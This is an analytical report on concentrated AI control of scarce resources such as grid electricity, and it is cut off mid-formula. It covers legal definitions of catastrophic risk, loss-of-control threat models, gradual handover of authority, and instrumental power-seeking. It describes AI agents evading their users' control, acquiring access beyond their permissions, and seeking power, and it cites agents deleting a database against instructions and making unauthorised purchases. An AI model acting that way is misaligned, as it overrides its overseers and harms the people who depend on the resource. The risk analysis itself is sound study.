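# Concentrated AI control of scarce resources: whether it is a catastrophic risk and how to measure it

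## What it means for AI systems to control a scarce resource

Concentrated AI control of scarce resources means that a few AI agents have the final say over something people cannot do without, such as electricity, payments, computing power or military logistics. This is still mostly hypothetical, but it has become worth studying because AI systems have begun to take actions as well as answer questions, and banks and power companies are among the organisations trying them out. The concern combines two older ones. Engineers and economists have long studied services that depend on very few suppliers, and AI researchers have long asked whether people could lose the ability to direct or stop a capable system.

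### Agents, base models and scarcity

"AI agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and finds it even between leading companies. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independent work on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. For a question about electricity, this difference matters much less than whether the system takes actions at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a simpler test, which is whether an AI system has tools that let it take actions. Similarly, this report uses "AI agent" to mean an AI system that takes actions through tools or machines and does not only answer questions. For example, a chatbot that explains how to open a valve is not an agent, but the same model becomes one if it is connected to the valve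 and can open it.

Most of the agents now in the news are language models running in a loop. The model receives instructions, acts through the surrounding software, and adjusts its next step to the outcome. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also counts self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation as agents, since they run in loops too. This broader definition is necessary for infrastructure because the controller of a battery or a pump may not use a language model.

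An agent runs on a trained model called a base model, or a foundation model in much of the literature. Many agents run on the same base model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, nearly all of which relied on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini). Two agents with different names, owners and jobs can therefore share the faults of the model they run on.

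A scarce resource is something in limited supply, so that giving it to one use denies it to another. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes a model of a bitterly cold week in Europe, in which software that trims heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. The report also warns that an AI system might divert power from older, less efficient homes if the grid performed best that way. The system would then be choosing who gets power and who does not, without any malfunction.

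Computing power is scarce in the same sense. National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026) describes a British pilot that simulated strain on the grid. AI software cut a data centre's energy use by more than a third in under a minute while protecting the most critical workloads. The cut fell on the less critical workloads, so a person or a system must have ranked them.

### Owning, deciding, advising and blocking

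Suppose a town owns a diesel generator, which it can sell and pays to repair. The engineer on duty decides which building gets the power, and a forecaster advises the engineer on when the hospital's demand will peak. The fuel supplier neither owns the generator nor allocates its output, but can refuse to deliver fuel, leaving every building without its power. An AI system could replace the engineer, the forecaster or the supplier's order desk while the town still owned the generator.

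The engineer has decision authority, which is the power to determine how a resource is used without a human approving each decision. An AI agent has this authority if its outputs determine how the resource is used, whether or not it understands or intends the result. The forecaster has influence, which is the power to change what others decide without making the decision. The supplier has the power to block. It can keep the hospital dark by withholding fuel, though it cannot light the hospital itself. How much power this gives the supplier depends on whether the town can get fuel another way.

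In the power industry, companies own the plants, but AI already makes some of the decisions about how they are used. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), generating companies use AI to bid electricity into the market and to help run plants, and it is an open question whether an AI-driven decision that breaks a reliability rule exposes the company to the same enforcement as a human one.

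The line between advice and authority is less clear than the definitions suggest. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely on automated systems without sufficient scrutiny. If nobody ever checks an AI system's advice, the system in effect makes the decision, even if the formal procedure assigns it to a person. Assessing a system's authority therefore requires looking at what people do with its output, especially whether they ever overrule it.

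### Three grades of delegation

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the grading of automation from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea machines to the levels that carmakers use for self-driving. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run alone on a narrow task. The level of delegation therefore describes an arrangement between people and a system, which people can change without changing the model.

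For scarce resources a coarser scale will do, one that turns on what a person can still do about a decision:

- Advice: the system recommends, and a human decides.
- Action subject to objection: the system acts unless a human steps in.
- Action without reversal: the system acts, and nobody has a practical chance to undo the result.

AI agents now advise California's grid operator on requests to take equipment out of service. The operator handles more than 500 new requests a day for generating equipment and about 200 for transmission lines across much of the western United States, and analysts need around 40 hours to review the requests for each day of outages. Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, describes a set of AI agents that goes through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, compares them with past outages, checks their effect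 on the market and flags anomalies. Human reviewers see the evidence in the morning and make the final decision. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with the grid operator, so this favorable account comes from a vendor. Khuhro also doesn't report how often reviewers disagree with the software, which would show whether it is still only advising them in practice.

Programmers have gone further in letting AI act without prior approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve each action by default, but they can turn this off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching for trouble,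 so that the agent acts unless someone objects. That seems right for code, where someone is usually at the screen and can restore an earlier version. It applies less well where stopping an agent is difficult. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop only 20 of their 30 agents, and on some business platforms the only choice was to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. If an AI system that allocated electricity had the same limitation, a person who objected to one allocation would have to shut down the whole system.

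The nearest everyday example of action without reversal is an AI agent that operates a web browser by itself. Two of the five browser agents in the same index, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to get involved once a task had begun. By the time the user can intervene, the agent may have sent a form or placed an order. The example is imperfect because a phone call can undo some of these actions. In electricity, the obstacle is more often speed. RAND describes a grid that AI is helping to run second by second, much faster than operators can respond. Whether a decision is reversible also depends on how long the people it affects can wait. A shop can refund a purchase days later, but restoring a hospital ward's power does not undo the hours the ward went without it.

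The same agent can have different grades for different actions. Several browser agents, for example, work unattended and ask the user only when they reach a login or a payment.

Advice is the most common grade of AI control today where the stakes are high, at least in British finance, which has the best data. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the two main financial regulators, surveyed 196 firms in 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans make and carry out. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even including planned deployments.

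Outside finance, the evidence is thinner. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions that agents took through its public API between late 2025 and early 2026. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% looked irreversible. The sample covers only one company's customers, a Claude model classified the actions, and about half of them were software engineering. This measure of human involvement is also looser than the usual meaning of "human in the loop", which Bengio and colleagues reserve for people who review and approve actions before they happen. The 73% probably includes both cases where the AI gave advice and cases where it acted unless a person objected.

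Nobody has yet counted the AI systems that control electricity. New York's regulator voted in September to make utilities report on their AI use twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Officials called it one of the first efforts of its kind in the country. In October Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, asked for a similar inquiry that would cover how much human oversight each system has. Tong knows the state's utilities use AI, but the extent is not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

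The grades are likely to shift. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) covers a July report for the FCA in which Sheldon Mills expects consumer finance to move from AI that recommends to agents that act within agreed limits. All these figures also count firms and actions, while the question here is what share of a resource AI controls. In the British survey, ten firms accounted for 62% of the AI systems that respondents rated most important to their business. If one or two very large firms delegated payments, the share of firms with autonomous agents would barely change.

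### Power through AI and authority held by AI

Much of the writing on AI and concentrated power is about a few people using AI to hold power over others. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a small group commands a huge AI workforce and no longer needs anyone else's cooperation. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* borrows the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way over resistance. It defines extreme concentration as a scenario in which AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people, who can no longer contest or reverse it.

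Decision authority held by AI agents is different, and it is what "AI control" means in the title. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) comes close to this meaning when it argues that certain advanced systems have become centres of power in their own right. The paper presents this as a claim about what the systems do, which doesn't depend on whether a machine is a person. But it also includes systems that shape what people read and believe, and much of that is influence in the sense given above.

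AI systems can hold authority over a resource without any person gaining power, or the reverse. A ruler whose AI systems only carry out explicit orders could have enormous power, while the systems have no authority. If forty small utilities with forty owners each handed dispatch to an AI agent, no person would gain power over the others, but agents would decide who goes without electricity. Some cases are mixed. 80,000 Hours discusses systems that someone has secretly trained to serve one person, and an agent like that only appears to hold the authority.

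An AI system can control a resource in practice even though its owners generally have the legal right to take that authority back. Whether it does depends on how long taking the authority back would take and what happens in the meantime.

### An invented example with four agents

In a hypothetical emergency, a region has lost its normal electricity supply and needs 100 units of emergency power. Four dispatch agents, A, B, C and D, control the available units. Each has decision authority over its own units, meaning it decides where they go without a human approving each decision.

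| Agent | Emergency power it controls | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 units | Same as B and D |
| B | 30 units | Same as A and D |
| C | 25 units | A different one |
| D | 20 units | Same as A and B |

People would need 12 hours to take over the dispatch and run it by hand, but the hospitals' own reserves last 8 hours. The number of decision-makers is also debatable, since three of the four agents share a model.

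Is such an arrangement a catastrophic risk in itself, a condition that makes a catastrophe more likely, or another dependence of the kind people already accept when they rely on a grid operator or a central bank? What could anyone measure, before something goes wrong, to find out how much control the agents have and how concentrated it is?

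## When concentrated control counts as a catastrophic risk

Whether control like this is a catastrophic risk depends on what counts as a catastrophe, and definitions vary widely. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which regulate developers of the largest AI models, set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In their book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković had roughly ten million deaths in mind. The European Union's AI Act gives no number of deaths.

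To compare the definitions, suppose the region has a million inhabitants and keeps its four agents after the emergency. The agents now have decision authority over all of its electricity, and they have done no harm. People would still need 12 hours to take over, and the hospitals' reserves would still last only 8 hours.

| Definition | How much harm | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | One incident, through one of three kinds of conduct by the model |
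| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | The same |
| Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | A "significant impact on the Union market" | A link to the most capable general-purpose models, and the potential to spread |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion is enough; 10,000 deaths or $10 billion is not | Damage on a global scale, from any cause |

### The legal definitions

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to harm above the threshold. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm has to come from "a single incident" in which the model does one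 of these things:

- It gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the act is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The agents fall outside this definition because of its list of conduct. Their clean record doesn't exclude them, since a risk can meet the definition before anyone has died. Suppose one of them misjudges a cold night and cuts off a district, and 200 people die. That is four times the threshold, but a bad forecast is neither a cyberattack nor murder, and an agent using the authority its owner gave it has not evaded anyone's control. On an ordinary reading, the risk of this accident is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

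It is a stretch to say that an agent is "evading" its users' control because they cannot switch it off without endangering patients. The word suggests something the model does, and here the users gave the control away. SB 53's reporting requirement is broader than its definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report any "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", even to one person, although the law never defines loss of control. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so an agent that ran military logistics for the Pentagon would generally fall outside it.

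New York's law now defines the risk in nearly the same way. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, reproduced by Counsel Stack, covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people and did not list evading control among the routes to it. On 27 March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that aligned the key definitions with California's, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) now begins with the same "foreseeable and material risk". The amending bill, also on the Senate's site, sets the threshold at "more than fifty people", and its third route is again "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that buying an ordinary AI application does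 not automatically make a business subject to the developers' duties. A utility that bought its dispatch agents from another company would therefore probably have no duties under the act, even though it decides how much authority the agents get.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, with a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning roughly that it can spread from a model to everyone who builds on it. The act's only number is a threshold for training compute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

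A code of practice sets out the details for developers. It names four systemic risks, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note in the *Loss of Control Playbook* of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that this wording, read literally, would already cover a coding system that wiped a company's database against instructions, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. They think the code's drafters cannot have meant this, because neither incident could have had a significant impact on the EU market.

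Control of a whole region's electricity could have that impact, so the code comes closer to covering the region's problem than either American law. The operators can physically shut the agents down at any moment, but doing so would leave the hospitals without power for four hours. Whether they can do it "reliably" depends on whether the word means without serious harm. If it does, the agents are a systemic risk before anything has gone wrong, provided they run on models capable enough for the act to cover. A simple purpose-built controller would not qualify, even if the region depended on it just as much.

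None of these definitions would make the region's agents a global catastrophic risk. Bostrom and Ćirković use that term loosely for a risk of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", and leave it vague whether harms between their two sets of figures count. Even a blackout that somehow killed all million inhabitants would fall in that range. Chin's threshold for a catastrophic risk is similar, at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the world's social and political order. To reach that level, one fault would have to hit many regions at once, for example through a base model that their agents share.

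### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers often write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. The hazard is the dangerous event and how likely it is, exposure is the number of people in its way, and vulnerability is how badly it harms the people it reaches.

Suppose that one agent supplies all 1,000,000 people in the region. Each year there is a 1% chance that a fault makes it cut everyone off, and one in 10,000 of the people cut off suffers a serious injury. The expected number of serious injuries is 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.0001, or one a year. If four agents instead serve 250,000 people each, and each has the same 1% chance of a fault, the expected number is 4 × 0.01 × 250,000 × 0.0001, which is also one a year.

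Concentration doesn't change this measure, but it does change how many people one fault can injure. The single agent's fault injures 100 people, twice the American laws' threshold of 50, while a fault in one of the four injures 25. More than 50 people would be injured only if at least three of the four failed together, and if their faults are independent, the chance of three failing even in the same year is about 4 in a million. But if three of the agents share a base model and one defect can disable all three, the chance of a 75-person incident is the chance of that defect, perhaps close to 1%.

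Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes the same trade-off in words. AI may make fewer errors than the people it replaces but still cause more accidental harm if a failure brings down a whole connected system rather than one part of it.

Concentration can also raise the average toll. If one of four agents fails, the other three may be able to send power to the district that lost it, but if a single agent controls all the power, no other agent can help. If this lack of help makes serious injury five times as likely for each person without power, the expected toll rises to five a year. The gap between 12 hours and 8 also affects the toll, because it determines how long the hospitals are without help.

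So concentration mostly affects exposure and vulnerability. It can also raise or lower the hazard. An agent that runs a whole region is a more attractive target for attackers, but its owner may test it more carefully than four small utilities would test theirs. In all these cases, concentration causes damage through a fault or attack, so if the hazard were zero, the product would be zero however few agents were in charge.

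### Losing a say for good

The product leaves out one possible harm, the loss of control itself, and people who accept the arithmetic still disagree about it. Some consider concentrated AI control a catastrophe in its own right if people permanently lose their say. Others consider it a risk factor, a condition that makes catastrophe more likely but needs a trigger. Sceptics would call it neither until somebody shows a specific path from the arrangement to the harm.

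The case for calling concentrated AI control a catastrophe usually rests on the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which Bales adopts: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Human extinction is the clearest example. Ord's other examples are an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship, under which people survive but lose the chance of anything better. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat the AI version as a separate category, permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses both its influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic way of regaining it. They allow that people might remain alive and prosperous throughout.

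The region is far from this. A twelve-hour delay is dangerous for a hospital but short for a civilisation, and a country outside the region could send engineers. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves hold that delegation alone doesn't establish disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who calls the region's agents a catastrophe has to explain what would take all of these away, such as a slow loss of skills and institutions as people come to need them less.

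"Disempowerment" can also mean several things. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, separates three, and the region's agents fare differently under each:

- Domination is illegitimate power over people. Having the power may be enough, even if nobody ever uses it.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build a good life, including their ability to get food and shelter.
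- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the shape of civilisation.

The agents incapacitate nobody while the electricity stays on, and four dispatchers in one region do not disenfranchise humanity. Whether the agents dominate anyone is harder to decide. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who has great power over the players but holds it with their consent and uses it for their good. The agents resemble the coach if the region's inhabitants agreed to the arrangement and can change it through their regulator or at an election. If the inhabitants cannot change it either way, and the agents could cut off their electricity without having to answer to anyone, then on this view the inhabitants are already dominated, even if no harm ever results. Bales mostly sets aside domination through unused power to concentrate on power that somebody actually uses,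 and accepts that some readers will not count the unused kind as disempowerment.

Disempowerment also does not have to be bad. Bales leaves this question open, but notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. Suppose the region's previous dispatcher was a governor who cut power to towns that voted against him. The inhabitants never had a say, and they may be much better off with the agents. A permanent loss of human influence is therefore a catastrophe only if people would have used their influence to make things better than the machines will, or if having a say matters even when it does not improve anything.

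Ord's definition relies mostly on the first of these, since it is about what humanity could have achieved. It clearly covers a permanent AI dystopia, but much less clearly covers a permanent arrangement in which people live well and cannot change who is in control. That dispute is about values, so measuring the agents will not settle it. But the assumption about using influence well is weakest for a single governor and strongest for a whole species over centuries, because only the species has time to correct its mistakes. This is a reason to count a truly permanent loss as a catastrophe, and also to demand strong evidence that the loss is permanent.

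Sceptics make this demand for evidence about the whole subject. The best version of their argument comes from Sienicki and Sienicki, who take AI disasters much more seriously than most sceptics do. They break the route to catastrophe into four steps: an initial failure, its spread, failed attempts to stop it, and failure to recover. Each step needs its own evidence, and proof that AI systems malfunction is evidence only for the first. Bales similarly concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to be extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

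This rule seems right for using the word "catastrophe", but it is too strict for risk factors. Bales compares threat modelling to the work of NASA engineers before a mission, who investigate failures that are plausible enough to matter without waiting for proof that one will occur. In the region, we don't know which defect will stop the agents, but any defect that stops them for 12 hours leaves the hospitals without power for four hours. The path from dependence to harm is already specific, even though its first step is unknown.

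### The Loss of Control Playbook

The Apollo playbook is the most developed version of the risk-factor view. Stix and colleagues wanted a definition of loss of control that officials could use, so they tried to find out what researchers mean by the term when they describe actual events. They read 130 works on advanced AI and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate how much harm the outcome would cause.

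They placed the 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to interrupt the damage already under way. From the graph they derived three degrees:

- Deviation is a minor harm that people can easily contain. Both the deleted database and the unauthorised purchase fall here, and the playbook does not count them as loss of control.
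- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. The other four scenarios are here, and all of them end in human extinction.

An economic threshold of about $1.4 billion separates deviation from the rest. Stix and colleagues based it on a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost $1 billion or more, and adjusted that figure for inflation. They chose the highest figure available; the same assessment used only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The lower figure seems to fit better for an agent that runs a power grid. If the region uses 30,000 megawatt-hours a day and each undelivered megawatt-hour costs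 its users $10,000, a total blackout would cost $300 million a day. It would pass the $100 million threshold after eight hours and the $1.4 billion threshold only on the fifth day.

One of the 12 scenarios resembles the region's case. American utilities hand control of much of the grid to increasingly powerful AI systems. The systems turn out to be pursuing the wrong target and impose widespread blackouts to keep the grid in balance. To estimate the economic cost, Stix and colleagues assumed that 5 to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the EU would go unmet for three months. They class the scenario as bounded because people could eventually end it.

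Stix and colleagues had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes of the graph. Every scenario therefore has the same score for severity and persistence. This matters a good deal for concentrated control. Agents that have done no harm but that nobody can safely remove would have low severity and high persistence, and the method cannot represent them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, and they list such cases as a subject for future research.

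The playbook also leaves out human disempowerment, because the nature of disempowerment is too uncertain for its method. However, two of its four extinction scenarios come from works on disempowerment by Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith. The playbook counts them as extinction because the passages it draws on describe extinction as the most likely form of disempowerment or a salient route to it. It puts the loss from extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of an older estimate and the world's total wealth. If humanity lost its influence but stayed rich, the same method might record no loss. The playbook omits disempowerment because of how it measures harm, so the omission is not evidence that disempowerment would not be a catastrophe.

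Stix and colleagues' most useful idea for this question is the "state of vulnerability". Society is in this state when an advanced AI system has, or could get for itself, enough resources, access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. People may create this state by giving AI systems authority in critical settings, under pressure from competitors or because they misjudge the danger. A system may also create it by getting around its limits and acquiring the access on its own. The trigger is either misalignment, meaning the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, or what Stix and colleagues call pure malfunction, an error with no wrong goal behind it.

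Concentrated control is a large part of such a state, and the region could already be in one even if every agent is working perfectly. The playbook therefore advises officials to keep AI systems out of some high-stakes settings and, elsewhere, to give each system only the access and permissions its task requires. People can make these decisions about authority without knowing what goes on inside the model.

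### Would a trigger eventually come?

Stix and colleagues go further and argue that a society that stays vulnerable will most likely lose control eventually. They reason that even if researchers solved misalignment, every system would have to run for its entire working life without a serious malfunction, and nobody could prove in advance that it would, so they consider each deployment a gamble.

The mathematics partly supports them. If a trigger has the same chance *p* of occurring every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% a year, the chance is about 10% after ten years, 39% after 50 and 63% after a century, and it keeps approaching certainty. But "eventually" can be a very long time. At 0.01% a year, the chance over a century is about 1%.

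The result also assumes that the yearly chance doesn't keep falling. If engineers learn from small failures and halve it every year, starting from 1%, the chance that a trigger ever comes is just under 2%. But Stix and colleagues reasonably expect AI systems, their permissions and their surroundings to keep changing, and each change alters the risk. An operator who replaces the base model every few months may swap known faults for unknown ones, so engineers may never get the steady improvement they would get from a machine that stays the same.

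Society can also leave this state. Suppose the yearly chance of a trigger stays at 1%, and in each year without one, people have a 10% chance of restoring a working alternative. The chance that the trigger comes first is then only about 9%. Stix and colleagues consider it implausible that society will avoid the state, given the economic and strategic rewards for handing over authority. They may be right, but they say much less about how long the state would last.

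The argument is weakest in its step from a malfunction to a disaster. The playbook's example of a pure malfunction is an old language model that responded to a rare string of characters by explaining an unrelated word. Such faults are practically certain to occur, and nearly all of them are harmless. The argument works only for faults that are serious enough to cause a disaster and that get past every safeguard, and the playbook doesn't estimate how often those happen. Part of the conclusion also follows from the definition of a state of vulnerability, in which a trigger is enough to cause a disaster. If people can contain most faults, society is not fully in that state.

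Stix and colleagues make a good case that some fault will occur, but their case that it will end in a loss of control is much weaker. They accept that strong safeguards might hold off the disaster indefinitely, at least in theory. In the region, some of the protection does not depend on the agents. If the operators practised until they could take over in 7 hours, or the hospitals bought enough fuel for 13 hours, the same fault would no longer leave a ward without power.

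## How control could collect in a few AI systems

AI agents could gain decision authority over a scarce resource in two ways. People could hand it over a little at a time, or agents could take it by going beyond what people allowed. Ordinary organisations trying to save time and money could bring about the gradual handover, even if the AI systems have no goals of their own. Researchers disagree about how likely agents are to take authority that nobody gave them.

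### Handing control over

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how competition could lead people to gradually hand control to AI. Managers who refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind rivals who do, which pressures them to follow. At first the AI writes emails and handles paperwork. Later it runs projects and departments, and eventually supply chains too large for any person to manage. Once AI sets the pace, a company needs more of it just to keep up. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes too expensive to consider. Control passes to AI through small decisions, each justified by saving time or money, without anyone intending to surrender authority.

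In the region with four dispatch agents, this might have started with a utility that used one agent to suggest which buildings should get power. The agent made good suggestions in seconds, while an engineer needed 20 minutes, so the utility let it act alone at night. Other districts chose the same agent because it had the best record. The utility then rebuilt its control room around the agent's output and stopped replacing engineers who retired. Suppose the engineers could take over in 6 hours at first, and each year without practice added 2 hours. After one year, a takeover would take 8 hours, which is as long as the hospitals' reserves last. After three years, it would take the present 12 hours. By then only an agent could keep the hospitals supplied, so the next district's work would also go to an agent.

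Hendrycks and colleagues give no data for these steps, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Experienced users of Claude Code stopped approving each action, which fits the early steps, but they kept watching the agent and interrupting it. People may plausibly lose skills in any work they no longer practise, but Hendrycks and colleagues assume this without estimating how fast it happens.

Competitive pressure also varies a lot. A trading firm that waits for a human may lose the trade, and a company that bids electricity into a market faces similar pressure. A regional grid operator usually has no rival that could take its customers, so it can make decisions more slowly if its regulator lets it recover the cost. The argument is most convincing for armies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a modern force without AI to be outmatched, and no regulator can restrain all the rival states at once.

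Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, express the cost pressure as a formula. They assume that an institution tries to minimise

C = w_H·H + w_A·A + L

Here H is the amount of human review, A is the number of tasks that go through AI, the two *w*'s are their unit costs, and L is the cost of delay. If AI is cheaper and faster than people, the institution cuts human review, first for routine tasks and then for less routine ones.

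The formula leaves out the cost of accidents, and including it can reverse the result. Suppose reviewing one dispatch decision costs $20 in wages and $10 in delay, and one review in a million catches an error that would have caused $100 million of damage. Each review then costs $30 and prevents an average of $100 of damage, so a utility that had to pay for all the damage would keep the reviewer. If hospitals and households bear nine-tenths of the damage, each review saves the utility only $10, so it has a financial reason to stop reviewing. The pressure to delegate therefore depends partly on who pays for accidents, which legislators and courts can change.

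### When past work attracts more work

Cost pressure explains why organisations would give work to AI, but not why the work would collect in a few systems. Shu and Wei offer a proposition about this. They assume that people send tasks to whichever system is most useful to them, and define the usefulness of system *i* at time *t* as

U_i(t) = q_i(t)/c_i(t) + η·m_i(t)

The first term is the system's quality divided by its cost. In the second, *m* is how well the system fits everything around it, such as the control room's software and the staff's habits, and η is how much that fit matters. Shu and Wei assume that *m* rises with the share of past work the system has done. They conclude that work will concentrate in the system with the highest lasting usefulness. That system doesn't need to be excellent, as long as it wins the comparison often enough for people to reorganise their work around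 it. More use can also improve its quality, for example by supplying more training data.

The argument depends on the assumption that *m* rises with past use. Without it, the best system would get the most work only until a better one appeared. But the assumption isn't enough to produce concentration, because Shu and Wei allow any rule that gives more work to more useful systems, which is too broad.

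Suppose two systems have usefulness 1.1 and 1.0, and each one's usefulness rises every round by its share of the work. If people divide the work in proportion to usefulness, the better system gets 52% in every round, because both systems improve by the same percentage. Another common rule, called softmax, makes each system's share proportional to e^U, where U is its usefulness, so the leader's share grows as the gap in usefulness widens. Under softmax the better system also starts with 52%, but it has 68% after five rounds and 98% after ten.

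So concentration depends on how strongly people favour the leader. A utility that wants a single supplier for its dispatch software gives all the work to one system, which favours the leader even more strongly. Many utilities that choose separately, with different needs, may together behave more like the proportional rule. Nobody has fitted the model to real data, which Shu and Wei call its most important limitation. The AI Agent Index showed that the models behind agents are already concentrated, but this feedback is only one possible cause.

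### What would stop the feedback

A limit on capacity prevents concentration only if it limits the agent itself, perhaps because there is too little computing power to run more copies. Agent A controls 45 units of emergency power and the region needs 100, so however good A is, at least 55 units must come from generators it doesn't control. But the utilities could install A's software on everyone else's generators, and one system would then dispatch all 120 units.

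Having several equally good models protects against concentration only if past use counts for little, meaning that η is small. Otherwise, under the softmax rule, two identical systems split the work evenly at first, but chance gives one of them a lead, which then grows as before. Common data formats could keep η small, because the effort of fitting one system into a control room would also help its rivals. The advantage from past use may also stop growing once every tool in the control room works with a system, which would let a rival catch up by reaching the same point.

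The region could also diversify deliberately and accept slightly worse dispatch. It would have to count base models as well as agents. A rule that no agent may control more than half of the power would change nothing, since even A controls only 45 of 120 units. But A, B and D run on the same base model and together control 95 units, so applying the limit to base models would force the region to change one or more of them. The alternatives would also need regular work, because an unused backup falls behind, as engineers do without practice.

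Shu and Wei propose limiting AI systems' authority instead of market share. Under their rules, AI systems would never make irreversible decisions on their own or directly control critical resources, and would gain new permissions only with outside approval. They prove that a human institution then keeps the most control, by a measure that counts only decisions nobody else can substantively reverse. This result is close to true by definition, because the rules already ban AI systems from controlling critical resources. Keeping the ban in place is harder, and Shu and Wei expect institutions to weaken it through a series of small exceptions, each with a clear benefit.

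### Why resources help with most goals

Agents could also acquire control that nobody meant to give them. The usual argument is that some things are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. For example, an agent designing a drug, running a shop or playing chess can generally do more with more computing power, and it can do nothing once switched off.

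Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of it. They used Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made up of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward. They defined the power of a state *s* as

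POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

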